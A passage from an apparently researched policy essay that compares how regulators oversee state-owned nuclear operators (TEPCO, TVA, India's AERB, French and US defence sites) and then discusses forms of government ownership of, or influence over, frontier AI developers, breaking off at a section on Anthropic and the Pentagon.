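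The negotiations in Brussels may help the ASNR, though nobody seems to have intended this. La Lettre's *Les négos sous tension d'EDF avec Bruxelles sur le financement des EPR2* (2026) reports that the European Commission asked for more electricity connections with France's neighbours, and for guarantees that other companies could buy some of the new reactors' output. EDF and the French state negotiated side by side to get an agreement before the end of the year. If France builds more connections, they will add to the spare capacity that makes it easier for the ASNR to order a shutdown.

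## Similar firms under different owners and regulators

The ASN never supervised a privately owned EDF, but other countries offer some comparisons. Japan changed both the owner and the regulator of its largest electricity company after the Fukushima accident. In the United States, one regulator oversees both a federal operator and many private ones. In India, the nuclear regulator long reported to the head of the department it regulated.

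### TEPCO before and after Fukushima

When the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, TEPCO was a private company, and its safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The independent commission that investigated the accident blamed "collusion between the Government, the regulators and TEPCO", as quoted in *Regulatory framework for nuclear and radiation facilities* (2012), a report by India's national auditor (CAG).

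In July 2012 a state-backed fund put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO, which could not meet its liabilities from the Fukushima accident. The state received 50.11% of the votes, enough to choose the board (The Japan Times, *Tepco to be nationalized on July 25 with ¥1 trillion transaction*, 2012), and could raise its share to 75.84% if TEPCO failed to reform. Yukio Edano, the minister of economy, trade and industry, expected state control to last for a "considerably long period of time" (Japan Today, *TEPCO gets Y1 tril in public funds, putting it under gov't control*). That September a new independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), took over safety regulation from Edano's ministry.

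If state ownership makes regulators lenient, TEPCO's state ownership should have loosened its regulation after 2012, while the regulator's greater independence should have tightened it.

The main test came at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's largest nuclear plant, with seven reactors. TEPCO applied in 2013 to restart units 6 and 7, and the NRA approved this in 2017. Running them would add about ¥100 billion a year to the company's earnings, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities*.

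Then security failures came to light. In September 2020 somebody at the plant used an ID card without authorisation. In January 2021 TEPCO told the NRA that a contractor had accidentally damaged equipment for detecting intruders. It went on to report faults in such equipment at 15 places. Nuclear Engineering International reported that intruders could have got in at these places since March 2020, because the backup measures were also defective. The NRA provisionally gave these failures its worst rating, which it had never used before.

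On 14 April 2021 the NRA forbade TEPCO to move nuclear fuel at the plant until the plant returned to "Category 1", the level for plants that need only routine inspections. TEPCO's *Receipt of Order Issued by NRA in Accordance with Article 43.3.23* (2021) quotes the order. Because TEPCO could not load fuel into a reactor without moving it, the order effectively banned restarting the plant. The NRA lifted the order on 27 December 2023, after inspections confirmed that security had improved.

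At ¥100 billion a year, a delay of that length would cost about ¥270 billion, more than a quarter of what the state had put into TEPCO in 2012. The ban probably cost much less, because TEPCO also needed local consent. The governor of Niigata Prefecture approved the restart only in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed the decision in December, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. Still, the security failures are unlikely to have made local politicians more willing to agree.

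Unit 6 restarted in January 2026 and returned to commercial operation on 16 April, after more than 14 years offline (Dalton (2026), in *Japan’s Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline*). It is the first TEPCO reactor to restart since the accident.

The NRA's long ban evidently did not end the plant's security problems. In November 2026 Niigata Prefecture asked TEPCO to look for organisational causes of repeated lapses and the NRA to respond strictly. One worker had left a controlled area with a colleague's ID card, and faults in the gates went back to about 2016, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発で同僚のIDカード使い退域、新潟県が東電に要請 ゲート不具合は2016年頃から* (2026).

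TEPCO is also behind schedule on the counter-terrorism facilities that Japanese reactors must have. On 26 November it said it would revise the timetable for units 6 and 7, partly because some of the concrete was uneven (日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026)). As a result, unit 7 will start more than a year late, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

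The NRA had already extended the deadlines for these facilities in August, which averted at least one shutdown (Ziegler, 2026, *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*). This concession was much like some of the ASN's, but it helped Japan's nuclear operators in general, not just the one the state controlled.

The 2021 ban is good evidence that an independent regulator can be strict with a company its government controls. Ownership may still have mattered, since the NRA might have been stricter with a private TEPCO. The accident had also turned much of the public against the company, which would have strengthened any regulator. And the ban was easier to impose than the ASN's order at Tricastin, because Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was not producing electricity, so keeping it shut did not risk a power cut.

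### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity producer, operates seven nuclear reactors under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC applies the same safety rules to private operators, so if it treated them differently from the TVA, that would be a fairly direct sign that ownership matters. The US President nominates both the NRC's commissioners and the TVA's directors, much as the French President chooses most of the nuclear safety authority's commissioners and the head of EDF.

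Several of the NRC's cases against the TVA involve retaliation against people who raised safety concerns. The NRC can't watch everything that happens in a plant, so it depends on workers to speak up, and its rules forbid operators from punishing them for it.

In 1996 the NRC proposed an $80,000 penalty against the TVA after the Department of Labor concluded that the TVA had not hired a former nuclear inspector for jobs at two of its plants because of the inspector's history of raising safety concerns. The NRC withdrew the penalty after the TVA appealed against the department's finding and won in a federal court. The NRC proposed another penalty, of $88,000, in October 2001 over discrimination against a maintenance specialist, according to Violation Tracker.

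In 2020, the NRC's staff imposed the largest of these penalties, $606,942, and barred a senior TVA executive from NRC-licensed work for five years (NRC (2020)). The penalty was about three times the total the NRC proposed in an average year between 2014 and 2018, based on figures from Utility Dive. NRC investigators had concluded that the TVA retaliated against two people who complained of a "chilled work environment", in which staff are afraid to report safety problems. A TVA director had filed internal complaints against both of them. The TVA put both on paid leave and dismissed one, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Dismisses Violations of NRC's Anti-Retaliation Regulation* (2021).

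The TVA then asked for a hearing before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of judges within the NRC. In February 2021, after a ruling by the NRC's commissioners, the staff withdrew its findings of deliberate misconduct on three of the four violations, along with the related actions against two individuals, but kept the full penalty. On 3 November the board ruled for the TVA on three violations and part of the fourth, without a full hearing. Five days later the staff cancelled the penalty and all four violations, according to the NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021).

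The TVA also lost a retaliation case before another federal body, the U.S. Department of Labor, which in 2019 ordered it to reinstate, with back pay, a worker it had dismissed after she raised nuclear safety concerns.

The 2020 case doesn't support the idea that NRC staff fear a federal company. But Konisky and Teodoro also expect public bodies to win more of their appeals, and the TVA escaped two of the three NRC penalties described here by going to court or to the NRC's judges. Without a count of how often private operators escape penalties this way, we can't tell whether federal ownership helped. The TVA may have been right, or may have had good lawyers, as a large private company also would.

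These cases are also a limited test, partly because the sums are so small. Even $606,942 is only about what a large reactor earns in a day. Another reason is that the TVA runs only seven of the more than ninety American reactors, so the NRC could shut one without endangering the national electricity supply. If the French regulator shut EDF's reactors over a generic defect, it could endanger France's supply.

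### What happened when American utilities sold their reactors

Hausman's 2014 study of American reactors covers many more cases. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money. Others expected them to manage the plants better, since an unplanned shutdown would now cost them a lot.

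Hausman used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how the sold reactors changed with how the others changed over the same period:

effect of the sale = change at sold reactors − change at unsold reactors

Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from 2.0 to 1.0 a year at the sold reactors and from 2.0 to 1.5 at the unsold ones. The estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of 0.5 a year, because the other 0.5 also occurred at the unsold reactors. The method is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales. Nobody can prove this, but it is plausible here because the same federal regulator oversaw both groups throughout.

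Hausman found that safety improved on several measures after the sales and that the reactors produced more electricity. In a summary for LSE, Hausman is more cautious, stressing that safety got no worse. Either result counts against the fear that owners who keep more of the profit will run their plants less safely.

However, the study provides little evidence about state ownership, because most of the sales replaced one kind of private owner with another. The sellers were mostly private companies whose prices state regulators set. Americans call such a company a "public utility" because it serves the public, even if private shareholders own it.

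The sales also changed how the plants earned money and, in some cases, how many reactors shared an owner. The utilities had earned a return on their investments that depended little on how well their plants ran, whereas the buyers had to sell electricity in competitive markets. Few utilities had owned more than one or two reactors, but some buyers bought many and could share experience between them. Either change could have caused the improvement. EDF already runs a large fleet, so it would gain little from consolidation. Stronger financial incentives might do more, but a state could also introduce those without selling the company.

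### India's regulator and its superior

India has done a poor job of separating its nuclear operator from its regulator. The Department of Atomic Energy controls the country's nuclear power plants. In 1983 it also set up the safety regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), using a power to delegate its duties to a subordinate authority.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General examined the arrangement in 2012. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) reported to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who also headed the Department of Atomic Energy and was in charge of the plants. The government appointed the AERB's chairman for three years "or until further orders", so it could end the term early. The department also allotted the AERB's budget and wrote the safety rules.

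The highest fine for breaking those rules was 500 rupees, less than ten US dollars at the time, and the AERB could not impose it itself. CAG's *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012) cited France's 2006 law as one of five foreign examples of a regulator with its own legal status, and concluded that the AERB was "on a very tenuous ground" as an independent regulator.

Official committees had been calling for change for decades, and one recommended in 1981 that the regulator have a basis in statute. The cabinet asked the department for a comprehensive reform in 2000, and the department revised drafts for years before withdrawing its proposal in 2007. The slow progress is unsurprising, because the department drafting the reform stood to lose control.

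The AERB's chairman, S. S. Bajaj, asserted in a 69-page reply to a parliamentary committee that the regulator had even ordered nuclear plants to shut down over safety, according to Deccan Herald. If so, the AERB had more independence in practice than its legal position suggests. The audit is strong evidence that the AERB was formally weak, but it doesn't establish how often the regulator gave way to its superiors.

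Parliament finally gave the AERB a statutory basis in December 2025, but the new law keeps much of the old conflict of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission sets up the committee that recommends the regulator's members (Toppo 2025, *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*). Members serve for three years, and the government can extend their terms by up to three more, so they have a reason to please it. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission also heads the council that hears appeals against the AERB's decisions. The AERB's chairman sits on the council too, which is unfair to the operators who appeal. The council's decisions can be appealed to an electricity tribunal.

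IMPRI's *Reforming the SHANTI Act*, an opinion piece by the journalist T. K. Arun, argues that the quality of management and supervision determines a plant's safety, whoever owns it. Arun wants India's nuclear regulator, the AERB, to answer only to a committee of Parliament, which would go further than the French arrangement.

### Separating the owner from the regulator

The table puts these cases beside the French one.

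| Operator | Owner | Regulator | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO until 2011 | Private | Part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Left a report of falsified records unanswered for two years |
| TEPCO since 2012 | State holds most votes | Independent authority | Banned from moving fuel at its largest plant for two years and eight months |
| TVA | Federal government | Independent commission that also oversees private operators | Escaped at least two penalties for retaliation |
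| India's nuclear plants | State | Reported to the head of the department that controlled them | Regulator says it ordered shutdowns, but could not impose fines |
| EDF since 2006 | State | Independent authority | Had to shut Tricastin and repair welds at Flamanville |

Japan had a weak regulator even though its nuclear operators were privately owned, and the French and Japanese authorities have both acted against large firms under state control. A regulator's independence therefore seems to matter more than who owns the operator. But the evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of countries that differ in many other ways. Cases in which a regulator quietly lets a state firm off are also harder to find and compare than dramatic orders and scandals.

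A better test would be a country that changed the owner of its reactors but kept the same regulator. France's purchase of EDF's last private shares in 2023 is a poor example, since the state already controlled the company. India may be a more useful one, because its new law lets private companies build and run reactors under the AERB, which also regulates the state's plants. In August 2026 the Department of Atomic Energy was still consulting on the detailed rules, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026), so any comparison is many years away. If the AERB is then stricter with the private companies, it may be because the head of the Atomic Energy Commission still has so much influence over it.

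## Where independent regulation stops: defence nuclear sites

The American nuclear regulator can fine the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the federal government owns, but it does not regulate most of the federal plants that make nuclear weapons. France also has an independent regulator for civil reactors and, like the United States, leaves the safety of weapons work largely to the departments that want the weapons. A government might treat military uses of AI the same way.

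### The French defence delegate

Lacoste opened his 2011 hearing by telling deputies that he headed a civil authority, the ASN (Assemblée nationale). A separate official, the delegate for nuclear safety and radiation protection at defence sites, was responsible for the military side. Lacoste said the two worked in perfect coordination and exchanged people and ideas. But the ASN had no authority over defence sites, which an exception to ordinary law placed under the delegate alone (Assemblée nationale).

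The President appoints the delegate by decree for a renewable five-year term. In May 2011 the President replaced the delegate two years early. The following year, in *Question écrite n° 4116*, Lesage asked the defence minister why, and suggested that the early replacement might call the delegate's independence into question. The ministry replied that the government could end this kind of appointment at any time, but gave no reason for the change.

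Nothing in the exchange suggests a dispute over safety. Still, a delegate who wanted to close a weapons plant would know that the government could replace them the next day, whereas the ASN's commissioners were much harder to remove.

The delegate also works closely with the ministers responsible for the weapons. In 2007 the economy and defence ministers jointly issued the order on how the delegate does the job (Ministère de la défense, 2007). The delegate proposes changes in radiation rules to the defence minister, who also names the delegate's radiation inspectors. This makes the delegate more like a company's internal inspector than an outside regulator. An internal inspector can be strict, and commanders have good reason to want safe submarines and warheads, but an inspector who is overruled by the minister has no one else to appeal to.

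Outsiders would struggle to find out how often that happens. The civil regulator publishes the letters it sends after inspections. The rule on naming defence inspectors, French Business Law's *Article R1333-169*, refers to the protection of military secrets, so the public is unlikely to see comparable letters from the delegate.

Where civil and military work share a site, the two authorities divide it by installation, so a company with both kinds can answer to an independent regulator for one and a government-appointed delegate for the other. The delegate oversees defence nuclear installations and any radiation sources inside them, while the ASN was responsible for other sources that the defence ministry held (Ministère de la défense). The authorities sometimes inspect together. At the Tricastin fuel plants in 2024, the civil inspectors covered 25 themes, including one, the operator's supervision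 of contractors, that they examined jointly with the defence authority (ASNR (2025)).

Defence nuclear sites differ from civil ones more in who enforces the rules than in the rules themselves. For example, a decree reproduced by the professional society SFRP (2022) treats "secret" nuclear installations like ordinary ones in protecting workers from radiation.

The merger that created the ASNR widened the gap between the two systems. Most of the IRSN's experts joined an independent authority, but a decree of 3 January 2025 moved the work of its defence and security experts to the defence ministry, according to ASNR's *Les actualités réglementaires* (2026).

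### Who guards the civil plants

Specialists distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns theft, sabotage and attack. Lacoste told the deputies that the ASN took a broad view of safety that included protection against terrorism. But the ASN said in its report for 2022 that authority over security belonged to the minister for ecological transition. A senior defence and security official in the ministry drafts the rules, issues authorisations and carries out inspections, even at EDF's ordinary power plants.

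In 2018 that official was also the ministry's secretary general (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2018). The ministry also ran energy policy, so the same department was responsible for electricity supply and for deciding whether the plants were well enough guarded.

The independent regulator mostly advises on these matters. In July 2022, for example, the ministry's security service sent the ASN four draft orders on protecting nuclear materials, and the ASN gave its opinion in October (ASN's *Avis n° 2022-AV-0411* (2022)). However, the ASNR is directly responsible for protecting radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and factories, against malicious acts.

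In Japan, the independent nuclear regulator handles security as well as safety. It imposed the long ban at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant over security failures. In France, a minister's department would have had to handle those failures, under pressure from colleagues who wanted the electricity.

### How America's weapons plants regulated themselves

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built America's nuclear weapons. From 1954 it also had to promote civil nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics complained that it was too easy on an industry it was trying to build up, and in 1974 Congress voted to abolish the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of civil reactors. The weapons plants went to a research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977.

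The reform separated the promoter from the regulator only for civil power. DOE went on making weapons and checking its own safety. The presentation *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the law's description of the Energy Secretary as "operator and regulator" of the defence sites.

During the Cold War the government shielded these plants from independent oversight to maximise weapons production, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). Secrecy made this easier, since few people outside the programme knew what went on in the plants.

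The results included plutonium fires at the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado in 1957 and 1969. Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium for decades and is still the most contaminated nuclear waste site in the Western Hemisphere. By the 1980s journalists were reporting polluted air, soil and water at weapons sites, and breaches of the rules protecting workers from radioactive material (AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

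Self-regulation doesn't explain all of this damage. Hanford began in the rush of the Second World War, when nobody had much experience of handling plutonium, and even a strict regulator would have struggled to make the work clean. But problems built up for about forty years before outsiders could force DOE and its predecessors to deal with them.

### A government that nobody could fine

State regulators who tried to punish federal sites ran into sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress can consent by statute, but the courts require unmistakable wording. Boes explains in *Waiver of Federal Sovereign Immunity and the Clean Air Act* how this requirement protected DOE after Ohio sued it over a uranium processing plant.

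DOE admitted that the plant had broken the clean water and hazardous waste laws. In April 1992 the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled that Ohio could not fine DOE for past violations, because neither law clearly allowed such fines. A court could still order DOE to comply and fine it if it disobeyed.

The plant could therefore break the law without paying a fine until somebody obtained a court order. EDF has no such immunity, but it can similarly avoid an administrative fine by obeying a formal notice.

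Congress responded to the Supreme Court within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992, which let states fine federal sites for past violations of the hazardous waste law. According to Knorr's *Requirements?... What Sanctions?*, Congress had not made the same change to the clean water law by late 1994. Under the Clean Air Act, one federal appeals court allowed punitive fines in 1999, but another refused them in 2003.

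Knorr argues that federal sites were often among the worst polluters partly because their managers didn't have to consider the cost of breaking the law. This is plausible, but the weapons plants also did unusually dirty work, and Knorr doesn't try to separate the two causes.

These fines might hurt more than a French fine on EDF, because when Ohio fines DOE, the money leaves the federal government. The US Comptroller General concluded that a federal agency must pay local air pollution fines from its own budget, which would leave its managers less to spend on their projects. Congress could replace the money later, but the agency would have to ask for it. A fine on a public body therefore works better when another government collects it.

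The Clean Air Act lets the President exempt a federal site from its rules if this is in the "paramount interest of the United States".

### An adviser with access

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in response to growing concern about the weapons plants. The board has five seats for experts in nuclear safety. The President appoints the members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party (DNFSB).

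The Board reviews DOE's safety standards, investigates dangerous events and practices, and examines how DOE designs, builds and runs its defence nuclear facilities. It can't give orders or impose fines. Its strongest formal tool is a recommendation to the Energy Secretary, who must respond but can reject it. In making a recommendation, the Board must consider the risk and whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible.

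The law therefore requires the Secretary to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and documents the Board considers necessary. The Secretary can refuse access only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need the access for their work. The safety of the weapons themselves is outside the Board's remit. For example, it oversees the safety of taking warheads apart at the Pantex plant in Texas but doesn't judge their design. The Board may still see information about weapons when its work requires it.

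According to AllGov, DOE went many years without formally rejecting a recommendation from the Board. It has since rejected Recommendation 2019-2, on the Savannah River plants that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in weapons. The Board was worried about accidents such as a fire after an earthquake, which could expose workers nearby. In October 2023 the Board asked DOE to report each year on its progress in upgrading safety systems there. The rejection evidently didn't end the work, but it left DOE free to decide how much to do and when.

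DOE was more receptive to Recommendation 2020-1, on its nuclear safety rules, and drew up a plan for carrying it out. In April 2026 it still had not delivered everything it had promised (DNFSB 2026). DOE must produce a plan when it accepts a recommendation, but the Board cannot enforce a deadline.

In 2018 DOE issued an order that sharply limited the Board's access to its contractors. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* reported that the department's assurances at a public hearing did not convince the Board. The Board, which could only advise, prevailed only because Congress then changed the law to limit the Secretary's power to refuse access, and confirmed that the Board could see internal deliberations as long as it didn't publish them.

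### One member left

The Board is now much weaker. It needs three members for a quorum, but only two of its five seats were filled in August 2025, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). One member left that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027 (American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*). After a year without a quorum, the Board can essentially offer only nonbinding advice, and it was due to reach that point by January 2026 (The Spokesman-Review).

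The defence act that protected the Board's access after the 2018 dispute also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, so a President can now disable the Board just by not nominating anyone.

DOE has also stopped cooperating on many matters. The Board reported no refusals of access for the first half of 2025 (DNFSB (2025)). For the first half of 2026, it reported eight and described its difficulties as the most significant in its history (DNFSB (2026)).

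Some of the refusals followed a memorandum of 10 March 2026, in which Sosson and another senior official reminded DOE site managers that the Board was "an advisory agency" without enforcement powers. They told managers who believed that a request might be outside the Board's authority to withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters.

One affected review covered the electrical testers that technicians use on nuclear explosives at Pantex. A stray current could be very dangerous. The Board's staff had asked for 33 documents. On 11 March the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that makes weapons, stopped helping with the review while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction.

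The NNSA also refused to show the Board the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic safety rules at Pantex, because it had "intended" the reviews "strictly for internal purposes". This is probably the clearest example of self-regulation, because the operator exempted itself from its own rules and the outside adviser couldn't read the reasons.

The law leaves it to the Board to judge what information it needs. If DOE decides which passages to black out, the Board can't check whether they were outside its remit. DOE does have some reasonable arguments for withholding information. Its sites contain many buildings that are neither nuclear nor connected with defence, and the Board has no authority over those. DOE officials also want to discuss draft rules in private, but Congress dealt with that concern after the 2018 dispute.

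These disputes come at a risky time, because DOE's Project Velocity is rewriting dozens of safety, construction and oversight rules to modernise warheads faster (Wilden 2026, *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform*). The Arms Control Association, which campaigns on these issues, thinks the project's purpose is to weaken safety regulation. Some of the old rules may well be wasteful, but the Board can hardly identify them while DOE withholds the drafts.

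The Board can't give orders, so it depends heavily on publicity. In the summer of 2026 it stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it worked with DOE to review them for sensitive information (Exchange Monitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*). In November it still lacked full access to the Nevada weapons site (Neugeboren 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

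Even so, the Board is more useful than no outside oversight. When government funding lapsed in autumn 2025, the NNSA sent most of its federal staff home while contractors carried on with nuclear operations. The Board's staff kept monitoring that work (DNFSB, 2026).

### Four degrees of oversight

The table sets out the main ways in which France and the United States oversee nuclear safety and security.

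| Arrangement | Example | What the overseer can do | How a government can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | American weapons plants before 1988 | Set and enforce its own rules | Tell its own officials to put production first |
| Internal inspector | French defence delegate | Inspect, and propose rules to ministers | Replace the inspector at any time |
| Outside adviser | DNFSB | Investigate, recommend and publish | Leave seats empty or refuse access |
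| Independent regulator | ASNR | Refuse permission and order a shutdown | Change the law, cut the budget or wait for a vacancy |

A country can combine these arrangements. DOE still regulates the safety of its weapons plants, but it has an outside adviser, and since 1992 state regulators have been able to fine it over hazardous waste.

A government's wish to control the pace of production explains why it keeps independent regulators out of defence work better than secrecy, the usual reason given. Secrecy is a good reason to vet inspectors and publish less, but it doesn't explain why they should lack the power to stop dangerous work. Staff at the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) have handled weapons information for more than three decades, and Congress gave them access on condition that they had the right clearances. The wish to control production may be justified in a war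 or a severe crisis, but the Cold War exemption lasted for decades.

The boundary between civil and defence work can also move. In August 2025, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) complained that DOE appeared to be encroaching on the NRC's licensing of new reactors. As the opposition, they had political reasons to object. But if a department can take over approving reactors it wants built, the government can bypass its independent regulator without abolishing it.

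## What a national AI project is and who would oversee it

EDF is clearly a state firm because the French state owns all its shares. Government involvement in frontier AI is usually harder to classify. A government can buy a private developer's services, lend it computing power, take a few per cent of its shares, or threaten to use emergency powers against it, which may give the government more control than the shares would.

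A national AI project is frontier AI development that a government owns, part-owns, directs or largely funds. The table sorts these arrangements by what the government gets from them.

| What the government gains | Usual arrangement | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A minority stake or a share of profits | Very little, unless the shares carry votes or board seats |
| Influence | Contracts, computing power or security powers | The terms on which it deals with the developer |
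| Direction | A joint programme | The programme's goals and timetable |
| Command | A state-run laboratory | Almost everything, including who runs it |

A government can have more than one of these at once, as the French state does with EDF.

### Shares in AI companies

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the American public. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that White House officials had discussed the idea for over a year with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, and the returns might pay for a dividend to American households. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders weren't "that far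 apart" on some economic issues.

By July, Altman was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). None of these reports describes an agreed deal, but the Trump administration has made similar deals in other industries. In May 2026 it agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in return for shares, including a reported 1% of the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries.

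A 5% stake would leave most of a regulator's financial penalties intact. If the state owns a share *s* of a company and fines it an amount *F*, the other owners lose

(1 − s) × F

A $100 million fine would cost private shareholders $95 million if the state owned 5% of the firm, $50 million if it owned half, and nothing if it owned all of it, as with EDF. A small stake also wouldn't add much to the government's financial interest, since the United States already taxes company profits at 21%. But a stake can gain value before a company has any profits to tax.

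The political effect of a stake could be larger than the financial one. EDF's dividends go into the French treasury, where few voters notice them. If AI companies paid American households every year, a regulator that delayed a profitable model would reduce a payment voters had come to expect.

### Influence without ownership

Under "soft nationalization", the government would gradually increase its control over private AI developers as its worries about national security grow. The idea is that this is more likely than a repeat of the Manhattan Project, the American government's program to build the atomic bomb, which people often think of when they imagine a national AI project. The government might begin by asking developers for data on their operations, then place permanent liaison officers inside them, and later insist on approving their largest training runs. It could also ask for a list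 of a developer's main customers or, at the extreme, become the only distributor of its models.

Supporters of this view think outright nationalisation is unlikely. Some AI laboratories are closely tied to the rest of very large companies such as Google, so separating them would be expensive and would meet fierce resistance in court and in Congress. If nationalisation removed competition, the United States might also lose its technical lead. And the government could probably get the control it wants for security without owning the companies, in which case regulation would be hard to distinguish from nationalisation.

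Events in 2026 fit this prediction only in part. The government has gained influence mainly as a customer. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use or alter it without approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. That same month, however, Trump signed an order on frontier models that expressly avoids any licensing requirement. The government therefore sought firm control over the AI it buys but only voluntary cooperation on the safety of models in general.

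The memorandum also moves some work towards government direction and command. It assigns national security research to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that works with private companies, and lets agencies develop their own AI where commercial products don't meet their needs.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", whose name suggests a national project. Its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump had not said what powers it would have (The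 News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so at launch it looked more like a coordinating committee than an AI developer.

One member of the task force is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. He may therefore have to enforce the law against companies whose success the task force exists to promote. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict before Congress split it up.

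### State-backed developers in other countries

Chinese AI developers differ in their ties to the state. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, began in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. Zhipu, a commercial developer, took investment from city-owned funds in 2025. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer abroad, grew out of a private hedge fund. But state control in China doesn't depend much on ownership, because even a private company can hardly refuse a direct request from the Communist Party.

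Gulf governments come closest to directly controlling their national AI projects. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government. In 2025, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, an AI company chaired by the crown prince. A regulator in the UAE or Saudi Arabia would have to oversee people close to the ruler.

European governments have mostly provided money and computing power. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, has put money into Mistral, a private developer in Paris, but Mistral's founders run the company. In Switzerland, two public universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025 after training it on a national supercomputer.

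The state-run laboratories have so far trailed the leading American companies, so no government has had to decide whether to delay a model it owned that was also the best in the world. That decision would be the closest equivalent to Flamanville 3.

### Should the public own AI companies?

People who want public ownership have different reasons. Sanders's proposal and the idea of a household dividend are largely about money, since AI may make a few companies extremely rich. Ackerman's main reason in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) is danger. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few "oligarchs" shouldn't control, and complains that the public can't see what happens inside the laboratories.

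A stake without votes would address the first concern but not the second. Full state ownership might help with safety, because the government could stop a project without proving that anyone had broken a law. It could also accept a loss of profit that private shareholders would resist. But ownership helps safety only if the government wants to be careful, and a government that sees AI as a race against a rival may hurry more than a private owner would.

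Adam Thierer rejects all these plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and counts equity stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalisation, a term used differently above. He argues that in both cases officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support, which would weaken competition and threaten free speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

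Thierer's argument is too sweeping when applied to a small non-voting stake, which wouldn't by itself let officials choose anything. It is stronger as a warning about favouritism. A government with shares in five AI companies would have a reason to protect them from competitors, and safety rules that only large companies could afford to follow would be a convenient way to do so.

The French case also suggests that Ackerman expects too much of state ownership. The state controlled Areva during the years when its forge kept unreliable records, but that control did not make the records visible to the public or even to the regulator. Ackerman's worry about secrecy is a good reason for outside inspection, which a private company would need as much as a state-owned one.

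### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over two limits on the use of its AI, Claude. Anthropic wanted more restrictions than the government did.

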